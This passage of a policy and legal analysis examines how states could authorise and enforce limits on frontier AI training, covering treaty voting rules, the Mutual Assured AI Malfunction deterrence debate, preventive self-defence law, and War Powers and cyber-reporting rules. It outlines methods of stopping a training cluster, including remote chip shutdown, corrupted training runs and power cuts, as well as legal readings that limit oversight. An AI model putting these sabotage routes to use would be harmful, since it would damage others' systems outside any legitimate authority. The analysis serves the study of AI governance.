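|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that there is a breach | Each state, until an agency exists | Mainly national regulators, with international inspectors | Executive Council, or a single state with credible evidence |
| Vote required | None specified | None specified | Consensus of the United States and China; no vote for a single state |
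| Measures | Domestic enforcement; report to the Security Council | Refusal of licences, export bans, seizure of chips, fines, sanctions | Monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions, sabotage, military action |
| Review of a mistaken measure | Negotiation between states | Not specified | Executive Council, afterwards |

None of the three proposals requires collective approval before every act of enforcement. In MIRI's draft, the states that joined would in effect authorise one another in advance to attack. Scher and colleagues defend this because they think the threat of enforcement would make the agreement work, and that spelling out the conditions makes abuse less likely than leaving the threat unspoken. That is a reasonable argument for writing limits on force into a treaty, but enforcement would still lack the neutral fact-finder that would make it credible to the target.

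The draft puts tighter limits on changes to its rules than on individual attacks. If delay would be dangerous, the director general can change the compute thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. A similar rule could apply to long-running Protective Actions, such as a blockade of chip shipments, but not to an air strike, which would be over before the Council could approve it.

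### The veto problem

The most common objection to requiring Security Council approval is that the American and Chinese vetoes would protect the developers who matter most. A veto can also protect an ally or stop fact-finding, as when Russia used one in March 2024 to end the work of the UN experts who monitored the sanctions on North Korea. MIRI's Executive Council has fewer members but the same weakness, because China and the United States could each block inspections of data centres in their own country.

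One answer is that the UN's founders created the veto to keep the organisation from going to war with a great power. Bombing a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war, so a rule that denied approval for it might be working as intended. This argument is convincing about force, but it does not help someone who wants to stop a dangerous training run in one of those countries by milder means.

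Vetoes would also be less of a problem if the United States and China agreed on a limit. Most of the remaining targets of enforcement would be in countries without a veto, and the two governments would share an interest in enforcing the limit. Britain, France or Russia could still object. Scher and colleagues expect that without enforcement elsewhere, a deal between the two would fail within a couple of years as developers in other countries caught up.

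#### Treaty bodies that vote by majority

States can create a body in which no member has a veto. The IAEA Board made its 2025 finding on Iran although Russia and China voted against it. In April 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, over the objections of Syria's ally Russia.

The convention also shows how a voting rule can favour inspection. A challenge inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it. Scher and colleagues took challenge inspections from this convention but reversed the rule, requiring every member of their Council to agree. The original rule would suit AI better, since a state with something to hide could not block an inspection by itself. However, states may still not use the power, as no member requested a challenge inspection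 in the convention's first 25 years.

A body that decides by majority vote cannot authorise force that the UN Charter forbids, but it could make findings, suspend benefits and recommend sanctions. It would be hard to persuade powerful states to join a body that can outvote them. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for companies' secrets. American AI developers would probably object to foreign inspectors for the same reason. Access to chips could be an incentive to join, much as the IAEA offers help with peaceful nuclear energy.

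#### Uniting for Peace

The UN General Assembly can take up a case when a veto has blocked the Security Council. It gave itself this role in November 1950 in its Uniting for Peace resolution, after Soviet vetoes had prevented the Council from dealing with the Korean War. Nine Council members, or a majority of UN members, can call an emergency session within 24 hours, and permanent members cannot veto the request. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures by a two-thirds vote.

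In May 1951 the UN General Assembly recommended an embargo on arms and strategic materials for the People's Republic of China, which was fighting in Korea and did not yet hold China's seat at the UN. An embargo on AI chips would be fairly similar. Members would not have to follow such a recommendation, but the few countries that make advanced chips and chip-making equipment could do the target a lot of damage even if they were the only ones to impose the embargo.

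Uniting for Peace is a weaker basis for force. The resolution mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, not for a threat to the peace. Training a large model inside one's own borders is at most a threat, unless somebody uses the model to attack another country. Lawyers also dispute whether a General Assembly recommendation can make otherwise illegal force lawful. A great power can ignore such a recommendation, as Russia did after the Assembly voted 141 to 5 in March 2022 to demand that it withdraw from Ukraine.

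#### Consent in advance

Before a dispute begins, states could also give up their ability to block enforcement. The 2015 Iran deal did this with a procedure called snapback, which the Security Council wrote into Resolution 2231. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore sanctions but not to block them.

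Britain, France and Germany used snapback in August 2025. A resolution to continue sanctions relief failed to get the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China rejected the result as invalid, which reduced its effect. Even so, snapback is probably the best available answer to the veto, because the permanent members agreed in advance on what would happen if they later disagreed. A compute treaty could similarly provide for sanctions or a chip embargo to begin after an independent finding of breach, unless a large majority voted to stop them.

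Governments could also build the requirement for consent into the hardware. Scher and colleagues mention possible shutdown devices inside large chip clusters that would let the United States and China disable each other's chips. Another option is chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences. Either would make it harder for a state to back out later, but governments would have to trust that a rival could not use it against them in a war or a trade dispute.

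Advance consent also has legal limits. A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, so the members of a compute agreement could not give themselves a right to bomb a country that had stayed out. Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty covers such countries anyway, relying on a broad view of self-defence. States can also leave. Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023. MIRI's draft would require a departing state to give a year's notice and to remove or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. It is hard to see how other states could make a nuclear power do that without the coercion the treaty was supposed to regulate.

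### Where the talks have got to

Governments have not begun to create most of this machinery. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, agreeing that many risks from AI are best addressed through international cooperation. In November 2024 their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement limited AI training or provided for inspections.

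After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

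Scher and colleagues describe a possible route to their agreement in six stages, with secure communication channels in the second and negotiations on training limits in the third. On this route the incident channel is progress, but it belongs to the part that requires the least of either government. It could still help enforcement, because a state that suspects a dangerous training run could ask about it before acting.

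The UN has focused on information and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a forty-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military uses. The panel assesses research but does not inspect data centres. The Security Council has also discussed AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed it in September 2026, according to the Associated Press. But a state that asked the Council to enforce a compute limit now would have to bring its own evidence, because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA to check it.

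## The case for acting abroad without international approval

A government that thought a rival was about to build a dangerously powerful AI might not wait for the Security Council, where the rival or its allies could block action. Some strategists expect governments to sabotage such projects on their own authority, and think governments could justify it. Their strategic case is stronger than their legal one, at least while the project has harmed nobody.

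### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of this argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

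If one state alone controlled a superintelligence, it might develop weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would fear for their survival either way, and they could not rely on a promise of peaceful use. They could also sabotage the project, because the most advanced developers need enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and most have weak security. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that states will threaten to sabotage any project that comes too close to superintelligence, and that these threats will discourage states from racing ahead alone.

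MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) summarises the threats as an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that starts with the mildest measures gives its rival a chance to back down.

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has finished its AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

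*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM both as a description of the AI superpowers' current position and as something governments should make more stable. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates these claims because someone can expect sabotage without wanting it. Assuming the United States leads, he estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage or attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. These figures are personal judgements, but together they put the chance of all three at about 25%, which is far from inevitable.

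There has also been little public sign of such sabotage. In April 2025 MIRI asked why states were not already threatening or sabotaging AI projects, apart from using export controls. Successful sabotage might have stayed secret.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt the premise that any state could gain a decisive advantage, because American and Chinese developers are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could become an enormous lead once AI systems do AI research without human help. If they are wrong, a state would have much less reason to risk a war over a rival's training run.

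### What MAIM leaves for approval

Hendrycks and Khoja do not require states to get anyone's permission for sabotage. They write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, and they expect governments to justify sabotage easily, at home and to other countries, once people understand the danger. In more stable forms, states would agree on inspections and enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to such an agreement, because wary rivals will not accept a halt that nobody can enforce.

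Requiring international approval would weaken the threat that MAIM depends on, because China or the United States could veto action against its own project.

Approval from a domestic legislature is easier to reconcile with deterrence. In January 1955 Congress authorised President Eisenhower to defend Taiwan by force if necessary, partly to show China that the country was united behind him. Congress could similarly approve a response to a type of AI project before one existed. But the approval would have to specify which projects it covered, and supporters of MAIM think some ambiguity about that is useful.

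### Whether a state would know when to act

The clearest trigger Hendrycks has suggested is what he and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. MIRI objects that a state waiting for this would be acting about as late as it could. A developer could also automate its research gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. A model's abilities can also grow considerably after training, in ways its own developer did not foresee, which makes them even harder for a foreign government to judge.

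Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. A rival that misjudged the line would learn of its mistake from the first mild act of sabotage.

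This is a fair point about deterrence, although other states may have left the grid alone for other reasons. But officials who deliberately leave a limit vague are also harder to control, because legislators cannot easily check whether the limit has been respected.

Poor visibility into rivals' AI projects is a more serious problem. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. American officials might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project.

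Arnold thinks the two kinds of error could reinforce each other. A state that expects its rival to attack on weak evidence has a reason to attack first. More spying might not help, because a government cannot tell whether a foreign spy in its laboratories wants to monitor the work or steal it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce them through inspections and regular communication. They are probably right that governments would be tempted to attack on poor evidence even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But MIRI points out that the remedy is circular, because a state is supposed to secure inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, yet without inspections it may not know which projects to threaten.

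MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a determined state. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. An AI developer that discovers interference can return to an earlier saved version of its model. In the tabletop exercises MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese sides repeatedly sabotaged each other, yet both kept developing AI. To deter a rival that expected to dominate the world, a state might have to threaten much wider attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

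In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that delaying a rival is worthwhile. The rival would have to spend money and time on protection, and if it fortified its data centres while refusing inspections, other states would learn something about its intentions. But they could misread those intentions, because a developer also has good reasons to protect its models from criminals and ordinary spies.

Some researchers at RAND would rather make such attacks less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose using resilience to discourage conflict over AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. A state that could survive a rival's lead would have less need to attack and would find it harder to claim it had no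 other choice.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on force

Two years before *Superintelligence Strategy*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had written about bombing data centres as part of a different proposal. His TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for governments to shut down all large training runs and agree on a worldwide compute ceiling that would fall over time, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wanted the members to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He later explained that he meant conventional weapons and was not calling for the first use of nuclear ones.

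Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They too want an international ban, and would allow force against a state that persists in violating it.

Under MAIM, rivals can keep developing AI while watching each other for a bid for dominance, and each decides for itself when the other has gone too far. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop everyone from developing it, including the enforcing states. Their proposal therefore deals better with the suspicion that a state is attacking a competitor to protect its own lead.

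A treaty cannot bind countries that refuse to join it. Unless the Security Council approved a strike on one of them, the treaty's members would need the same legal justification as a state acting alone.

### Self-defence before an attack

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that other states could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. They were answering Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". But Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence only against an armed attack, and a company training a model inside its own country has not attacked anyone.

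The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. So if bombing a foreign data centre would break the UN Charter, announcing a readiness to bomb it would too.

Many governments nevertheless accept that a state can defend itself against an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and set the ship on fire. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that it had used no more force than that need required.

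A training run that has harmed nobody would almost certainly fail this test. It takes weeks or months, so other governments have time to deliberate, and they can protest, stop selling chips or go to the Security Council. Self-defence is also a right to resist attacks, and the danger may instead be an accident, such as a company losing control of its system. The case would be much stronger if intelligence showed that a government meant to use the finished model in an attack within days.

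Some lawyers think the *Caroline* test puts too much weight on time. On a wider reading, a state can act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself, even if the attack is still some way off. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts took this view. They required that the other side be clearly committed to launching an armed attack and that the defender be about to lose its chance to stop it.

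The part about timing fits AI very well, because a project is much harder to stop once the developer can copy the finished weights. The part about commitment does not, because a company that hopes to sell a powerful model, or even a government that wants one for its army, has not committed itself to an attack. Without that condition, a state could justify bombing any rival's weapons factory before it opened.

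### The Osirak strike

Israel relied on similar reasoning on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor under construction near Baghdad. The Israeli government argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear bombs. It also argued that Israel had to act before the reactor started operating, because bombing it later would spread radioactive material over the city.

The Security Council rejected the claim twelve days later. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487* (1981), which strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The resolution noted that Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that the IAEA had found its safeguards there satisfactory, and it called the attack a serious threat to the whole system of inspections. The Council considered Iraq entitled to redress but did not impose sanctions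 on Israel.

Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a bad precedent for attacking a data centre, because the UN Security Council condemned it, and a reactor that might produce material for a bomb is at least as closely connected to a weapon as a cluster of chips that might produce a dangerous model. A government could reply that inspectors had been visiting Osirak, while nobody inspects AI training, so no neutral body could have cleared the project. That is a reasonable argument for demanding an inspection, but a poor one for launching a strike without demanding an inspection first.

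It is also unclear whether the strike made Israel safer. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the strike led Iraq's leaders to begin a determined and secret weapons programme. A government whose data centre was bombed might similarly spread its next project over several hidden sites.

Other governments are not always so critical. Few protested in 2007 when Israel destroyed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a secret reactor, and the Security Council did not condemn the strike. Israel did not publicly admit responsibility until 2018, so it offered no legal justification for others to accept. A state that secretly sabotaged an AI project might hope for a similar lack of protest, but this would do little to change the law.

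### The strikes on Iran

Israel began striking Iran on 13 June 2025 and gave the Security Council its reasons the same day. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, Israel's representative claimed self-defence and accused Iran of enriching uranium beyond any civilian need, obstructing inspectors and developing plans for warheads. Four days later, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, acknowledged that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

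On 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Five days later it told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence, helping Israel defend itself. This claim was valid only if Israel's own claim of self-defence was. Just Security found it unconvincing, on the principle that a state's military capacity to injure or even destroy another is not enough to justify force. It also noted that the United States had justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by arguing that Iraq had breached a Security Council ceasefire resolution, not by claiming a right of preventive self-defence. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) likewise concluded that the June strikes were unlawful.

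The United States and Israel began a much larger campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Michael Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, made the legal case for it in a letter that the United Nations circulated as *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). He again invoked self-defence and the defence of Israel, and called the campaign the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict". He argued that any assessment of the threat's imminence had to consider decades of Iranian conduct, beginning with the seizure of the US embassy in 1979. He also claimed that the United States had exhausted peaceful measures.

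Critics disputed nearly all of this. DAWN (2026), an advocacy group concerned with the Middle East, applied the *Caroline* test and pointed to a weeks-long military build-up. The parties had also held three rounds of talks, which the Omani mediator described as a breakthrough the day before the strikes. More than 100 international law experts called the campaign a clear violation of the Charter, in a letter that Globeistan republished as *Over 100 international law experts warn*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the state using force must justify it.

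Even someone who accepted Waltz's arguments would find them hard to apply to AI. The United States and Iran had already exchanged fire, and Iran had supplied weapons to groups that attacked American troops. The United States and China are not in an armed conflict, and a company in a neutral country would have no comparable history of hostilities. But if a government sabotaged a target abroad and the target hit back, the government could then describe its next attack as part of an ongoing conflict, without having to show a new imminent threat.

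The strikes also support MIRI's doubts about what sabotage can achieve. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* notes that President Trump claimed the June 2025 attack had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. Less than nine months later, Waltz listed Iran's efforts to rebuild its nuclear programme among the reasons for a war. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that even a short delay was useful. But a government considering a third or fourth attack on China's data centres would have to take into account that China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons.

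The United States reported these operations to the Security Council, as Article 51 requires, five days after the 2025 strikes and ten days after the 2026 campaign began. A state that justified covert sabotage as self-defence would have to reveal the sabotage in order to report it. The International Court of Justice observed in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States, that the lack of a report may suggest a state did not believe it was acting in self-defence.

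### Countermeasures and necessity

A state that cannot claim self-defence may still be able to take countermeasures. These are acts short of force that would normally break international law, but that a state may take to make another state stop its own breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual conditions in 2001. The injured state should first demand that the other comply, and normally give notice and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it must end when the breach does.

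The main obstacle is that no general rule of international law forbids a country from training a powerful model. Other states can take countermeasures only after the host state has broken an obligation. The developer is also likely to be a private company, whose actions do not automatically count as the state's. The best argument is probably that states have a duty to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to their neighbours, and that a government breaks this duty if it knowingly lets a reckless project continue. Lawyers developed the duty mainly for pollution and similar harms, and no international court has applied it to AI training.

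A compute treaty would change this for the states that joined. If a member let a developer exceed the treaty's limit, other members could respond by suspending obligations they owed it, such as a promise to keep supplying chips. They might also be allowed to disrupt the training run temporarily, if this did not amount to force, but they would not be allowed to destroy the data centre.

The plea of necessity may suit an untested danger better, because it does not require the other state to have done anything wrong. A state can use it to excuse a breach of international law that was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that even a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain enough. It still rejected Hungary's plea for abandoning a dam project with Slovakia, because the environmental risks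 Hungary cited were too uncertain. The plea would be harder to make over superintelligence, because forecasts about it are much less certain than forecasts about a dam.

Necessity cannot excuse aggression, so it would be very unlikely to cover an air strike. A state also cannot invoke necessity if it helped create the danger. The United States and China would both have trouble meeting that condition, because their own developers are competing to build such models. A country that had already stopped its companies from training them would have a better claim.

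## Whether the rules for military force fit compute and software

In the authorisation debate, those who want prior approval compare coercing a developer to going to war, while those who want officials free to act cite the many times presidents have used force without Congress's approval. Either comparison is useful only if measures against chips and software would cross the thresholds at which the rules on force begin to apply: "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution, "war" in the US Constitution and "use of force" in the UN Charter. Government lawyers have interpreted the two American thresholds so narrowly that even some bombing campaigns fall below them.

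### "Hostilities" over Libya

Congress did not define "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution of 1973. The House committee explained in its report that it chose the word over "armed conflict" because it was somewhat broader and could include a confrontation "in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear danger of fighting. Two years later, the executive branch gave Congress a much narrower definition, which required US units to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* considers it dubious to prefer the executive's later view to that of the Congress that passed the law over a veto.

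The narrower definition mattered in 2011. The UN Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and the United States began bombing the country on 19 March. It handed command to NATO within about two weeks, but American aircraft and drones were still making some strikes when the sixty-day limit passed on 20 May.

In *Libya and War Powers*, his Senate testimony as the State Department's legal adviser, Koh (2011) gave four reasons why the US operation in Libya did not amount to hostilities. First, the mission was limited, and US forces mainly supported their allies. Second, US forces had suffered no casualties and faced little danger. Third, the operation was unlikely to escalate into a wider war with American ground troops. Fourth, the violence was modest compared with earlier campaigns such as Kosovo in 1999. Koh accepted that he might have concluded otherwise if any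 of these factors had been missing.

Koh also told senators in written answers, *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011), that American forces were in an "armed conflict" in Libya under international law. That is hard to reconcile with the House report, which treated hostilities as the broader term. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose advice normally binds the executive branch, had reportedly disagreed with Koh's position. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a text declaring the operations hostilities.

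### The boat strikes of 2025

On 2 September 2025 the United States began air strikes on boats it accused of smuggling drugs. President Trump reported the first strike to Congress two days later, which started the sixty-day period. By 2 November, the day before it ended, the administration had disclosed 15 strikes that had killed 65 people.

The head of the OLC, T. Elliot Gaiser, then told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* reports that a senior official said the Resolution applies to placing American service members "in harm's way". Drones launched from ships carried out most of the strikes, and the ships were too far away for the crews of the targeted boats to endanger anyone aboard them.

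This argument relies mainly on one of Koh's four factors, the danger to US forces. It also departs from earlier practice. Just Security lists missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, on radar sites in Yemen in 2016, and on Syria in 2017 and 2018. Presidents reported all of these strikes to Congress as hostilities, although the risk to American forces was small.

The difference between the two readings would matter for an attack on compute. The United States could attack a data centre with cruise missiles or malware without exposing any American to return fire. On the 2025 reading, a president could therefore keep attacking foreign data centres for more than sixty days without authorisation. On Koh's reading, an attack on a Chinese data centre would probably count as hostilities because it could escalate into a much larger war.

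The administration relied on the absence of fighting again in 2026, during the war with Iran. On 1 May, around the time the sixty-day limit expired, Trump told Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since 7 April. Democrats replied that the continuing American naval blockade counted as hostilities, according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). *Letter to OLC* (2026), from Senator Kelly's office, called Trump's statement false and asked the administration to publish its legal opinions. If a blockade does not count as hostilities when neither side is firing, a navy could presumably stop shipments of AI chips for months without starting the sixty-day clock.

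### What the executive branch counts as war

Even if an operation complies with the War Powers Resolution, the Constitution may require Congress to approve it, because only Congress can declare war. The Justice Department's *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011) sets out the OLC's test for whether approval is needed. To act without it, the president needs a sufficiently important national interest, and the operation's expected "nature, scope, and duration" must fall short of war. The OLC thinks war usually means prolonged and substantial fighting that exposes American forces to significant risk. It had earlier concluded that sending about 20,000 troops to Haiti in 1994 and another 20,000 to Bosnia in 1995 would not be war.

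A president worried about a foreign AI project could easily identify a national interest. For Libya, the OLC accepted regional stability and the credibility of the Security Council as national interests. It did not think American law required a Security Council resolution, but it treated upholding one as a reason to use force. International approval of an attack on a data centre could therefore make it easier for a president to act without Congress.

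The second part of the test has also become less demanding. In December 2025 the OLC assessed a plan to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which American forces carried out on 3 January. The force included ground troops and more than 150 aircraft, and the OLC expected as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites along its route. Pompilio (2026), in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, reports that the OLC nevertheless concluded that the operation would not amount to war in the constitutional sense.

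Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* points out that the OLC approved the Haiti deployment partly because no bombing would precede it, and the Libya bombing partly because no invasion would follow. But the Venezuela operation combined bombing with ground troops. The OLC's Venezuela memo was also cautious, finding only that the president "likely could conclude" that the operation was not war.

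If the Venezuela raid was not war, one missile fired at an undefended data centre would not be either, unless it risked a conflict with a major power. But this test for what counts as war is the executive's own, and neither Congress nor the courts have ever endorsed it.

### The "scale and effects" test

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding study of cyber law, classes a cyber operation as a use of force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would qualify as a use of force. The manual adapts the phrase from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in the Nicaragua case.

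An operation that kills people or causes more than trivial physical damage is clearly a use of force. In less obvious cases, the experts expected governments to consider eight factors, including how severe, immediate and direct the harm is, how deeply the operation intrudes into the target's systems, and whether it has a military character. Economic pressure does not count as force. In 1945 the delegates drafting the UN Charter rejected a Brazilian proposal to extend its ban on force to economic measures.

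The standard case is Stuxnet, a worm that changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. It probably wrecked about a thousand machines. The Tallinn Manual's first edition, published in 2013, reports that its experts agreed this was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack, which would have entitled Iran to respond with force in self-defence. Stuxnet is better evidence of what lawyers think than of what states accept, because no government has officially admitted responsibility and Iran did not formally claim to be the victim of an armed attack.

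Corrupting a training run is different because nothing physical breaks. The developer might lose months of work and a lot of money, but it could start again on the same chips. Governments disagree about whether such operations are a use of force. In a 2012 speech on cyber law, Harold Koh, then legal adviser to the US State Department, concentrated on operations that cause death, injury or significant destruction, such as triggering a nuclear meltdown or opening a dam above a town. France announced in 2019 that it did not rule out treating an operation without physical effects as a use of force. A government could therefore sabotage a foreign model believing it had not used force, while the target's government believed it had.

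### Reports to Congress on cyber operations

Congress has written separate rules for cyber operations, but they mostly require reports. Under 10 U.S.C. 395, the defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. An operation generally qualifies if US forces are not in acknowledged hostilities with the target and there is at least a medium risk of consequences such as collateral effects or political retaliation. Another section, 10 U.S.C. 484, requires quarterly briefings.

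Section 395 covers operations against a foreign terrorist organisation or "a country". Officials might argue that a private company's data centre is neither, so Congress should clarify the section's scope if it wants to be told about sabotage of AI developers.

If the CIA does the work as covert action, the president must approve it in a written finding and notify the intelligence committees. But since 2018, the law has treated secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities, which do not need a finding. The president could therefore avoid writing one by giving the job to Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, instead.

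The same 2018 statute authorises some cyber operations in advance. If Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an active and systematic campaign of cyberattacks on the United States, the military may take proportionate action to disrupt it. Training a powerful model is not a cyberattack, so this authority would not cover sabotaging a project that had harmed nobody.

Brookings' *The Iran war and the War Powers Resolution* mentions a newer duty to report defensive attacks even when the attacks do not start the sixty-day clock. This duty would help Congress learn of some operations, but, like the cyber statutes, it does not give members a vote.

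### One cluster and five ways to stop it

Suppose a private company based in a country at peace with the United States plans to train a frontier model on a cluster of 100,000 chips. The country has not joined any compute treaty. The US government could try to prevent the training in five ways.

The US government could refuse an export licence for the chips before they are delivered. This would be economic pressure rather than force and would involve no soldiers or hackers, so neither the War Powers Resolution nor the OLC's test would apply. The UN Charter would not forbid it either.

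If the chips had already arrived, the government might disable them remotely. Ansari describes a design that puts thousands of small security blocks on each chip, each able to shut off essential circuits when a usage allowance runs out. On an Nvidia H100, 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of the chip's area, but nobody has built a working prototype. Declining to renew the allowance would be much like refusing an export licence if the company had bought the chips on those terms. Hacking into the chips and ruining them permanently would be more like Stuxnet, since the company would have to replace its hardware.

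Hackers could instead corrupt the training run by altering the data or the calculations so that the finished model did not work, and the company might not notice for weeks. The loss could exceed the cost of replacing a few thousand chips, yet lawyers would find it harder to classify the attack as force.

Cutting the power supply would have less predictable effects. If the hackers opened a switch that served only the cluster, the company could close it. If they destroyed transformers or blacked out a nearby town, the operation would come much closer to a use of force. Past practice does not establish exactly what counts as one. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and governments did not generally describe it as an armed attack.

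Firing a missile at the building would clearly be a use of force, even at night with nobody inside. Past presidents would have reported the strike to Congress as hostilities. Under the boat-strike reading, it might not count as hostilities, as long as the forces firing the missile were out of danger.

| Measure | "Hostilities" | "War" on the OLC's test | "Use of force" | Specific report to Congress |
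|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused export licence | No | No | No | None |
| Chips disabled under terms of sale | No | No | Probably not | None |
| Chips ruined by hackers | Probably not | No | Probably | Within 48 hours if a sensitive military operation; presidential finding if covert action |
| Corrupted training run | Probably not | No | Disputed | Same as for ruined chips |
| Power cut by hackers | Probably not, unless fighting is likely to follow | No | Depends on damage and danger to people | Same as for ruined chips |
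| Missile | Yes on earlier practice; perhaps not on the 2025 reading | Probably not, unless escalation is likely | Yes | Within 48 hours if it counts as hostilities |

In every case the company fails to train its model, but the rules depend on how the government stops it. This is partly sensible, because a missile can kill people and start a war, so a government should face more obstacles before firing one than before refusing a licence. The rules also give officials some reason to choose a less violent measure.

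The treatment of sabotage is harder to defend. The law requires less outside scrutiny when officials secretly ruin a foreign company's work than when they bomb an empty building, even if the loss is the same and retaliation is almost as likely. Under the executive's current readings of the law, quite possibly none of the measures in the table would need a vote in Congress at any stage.

### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

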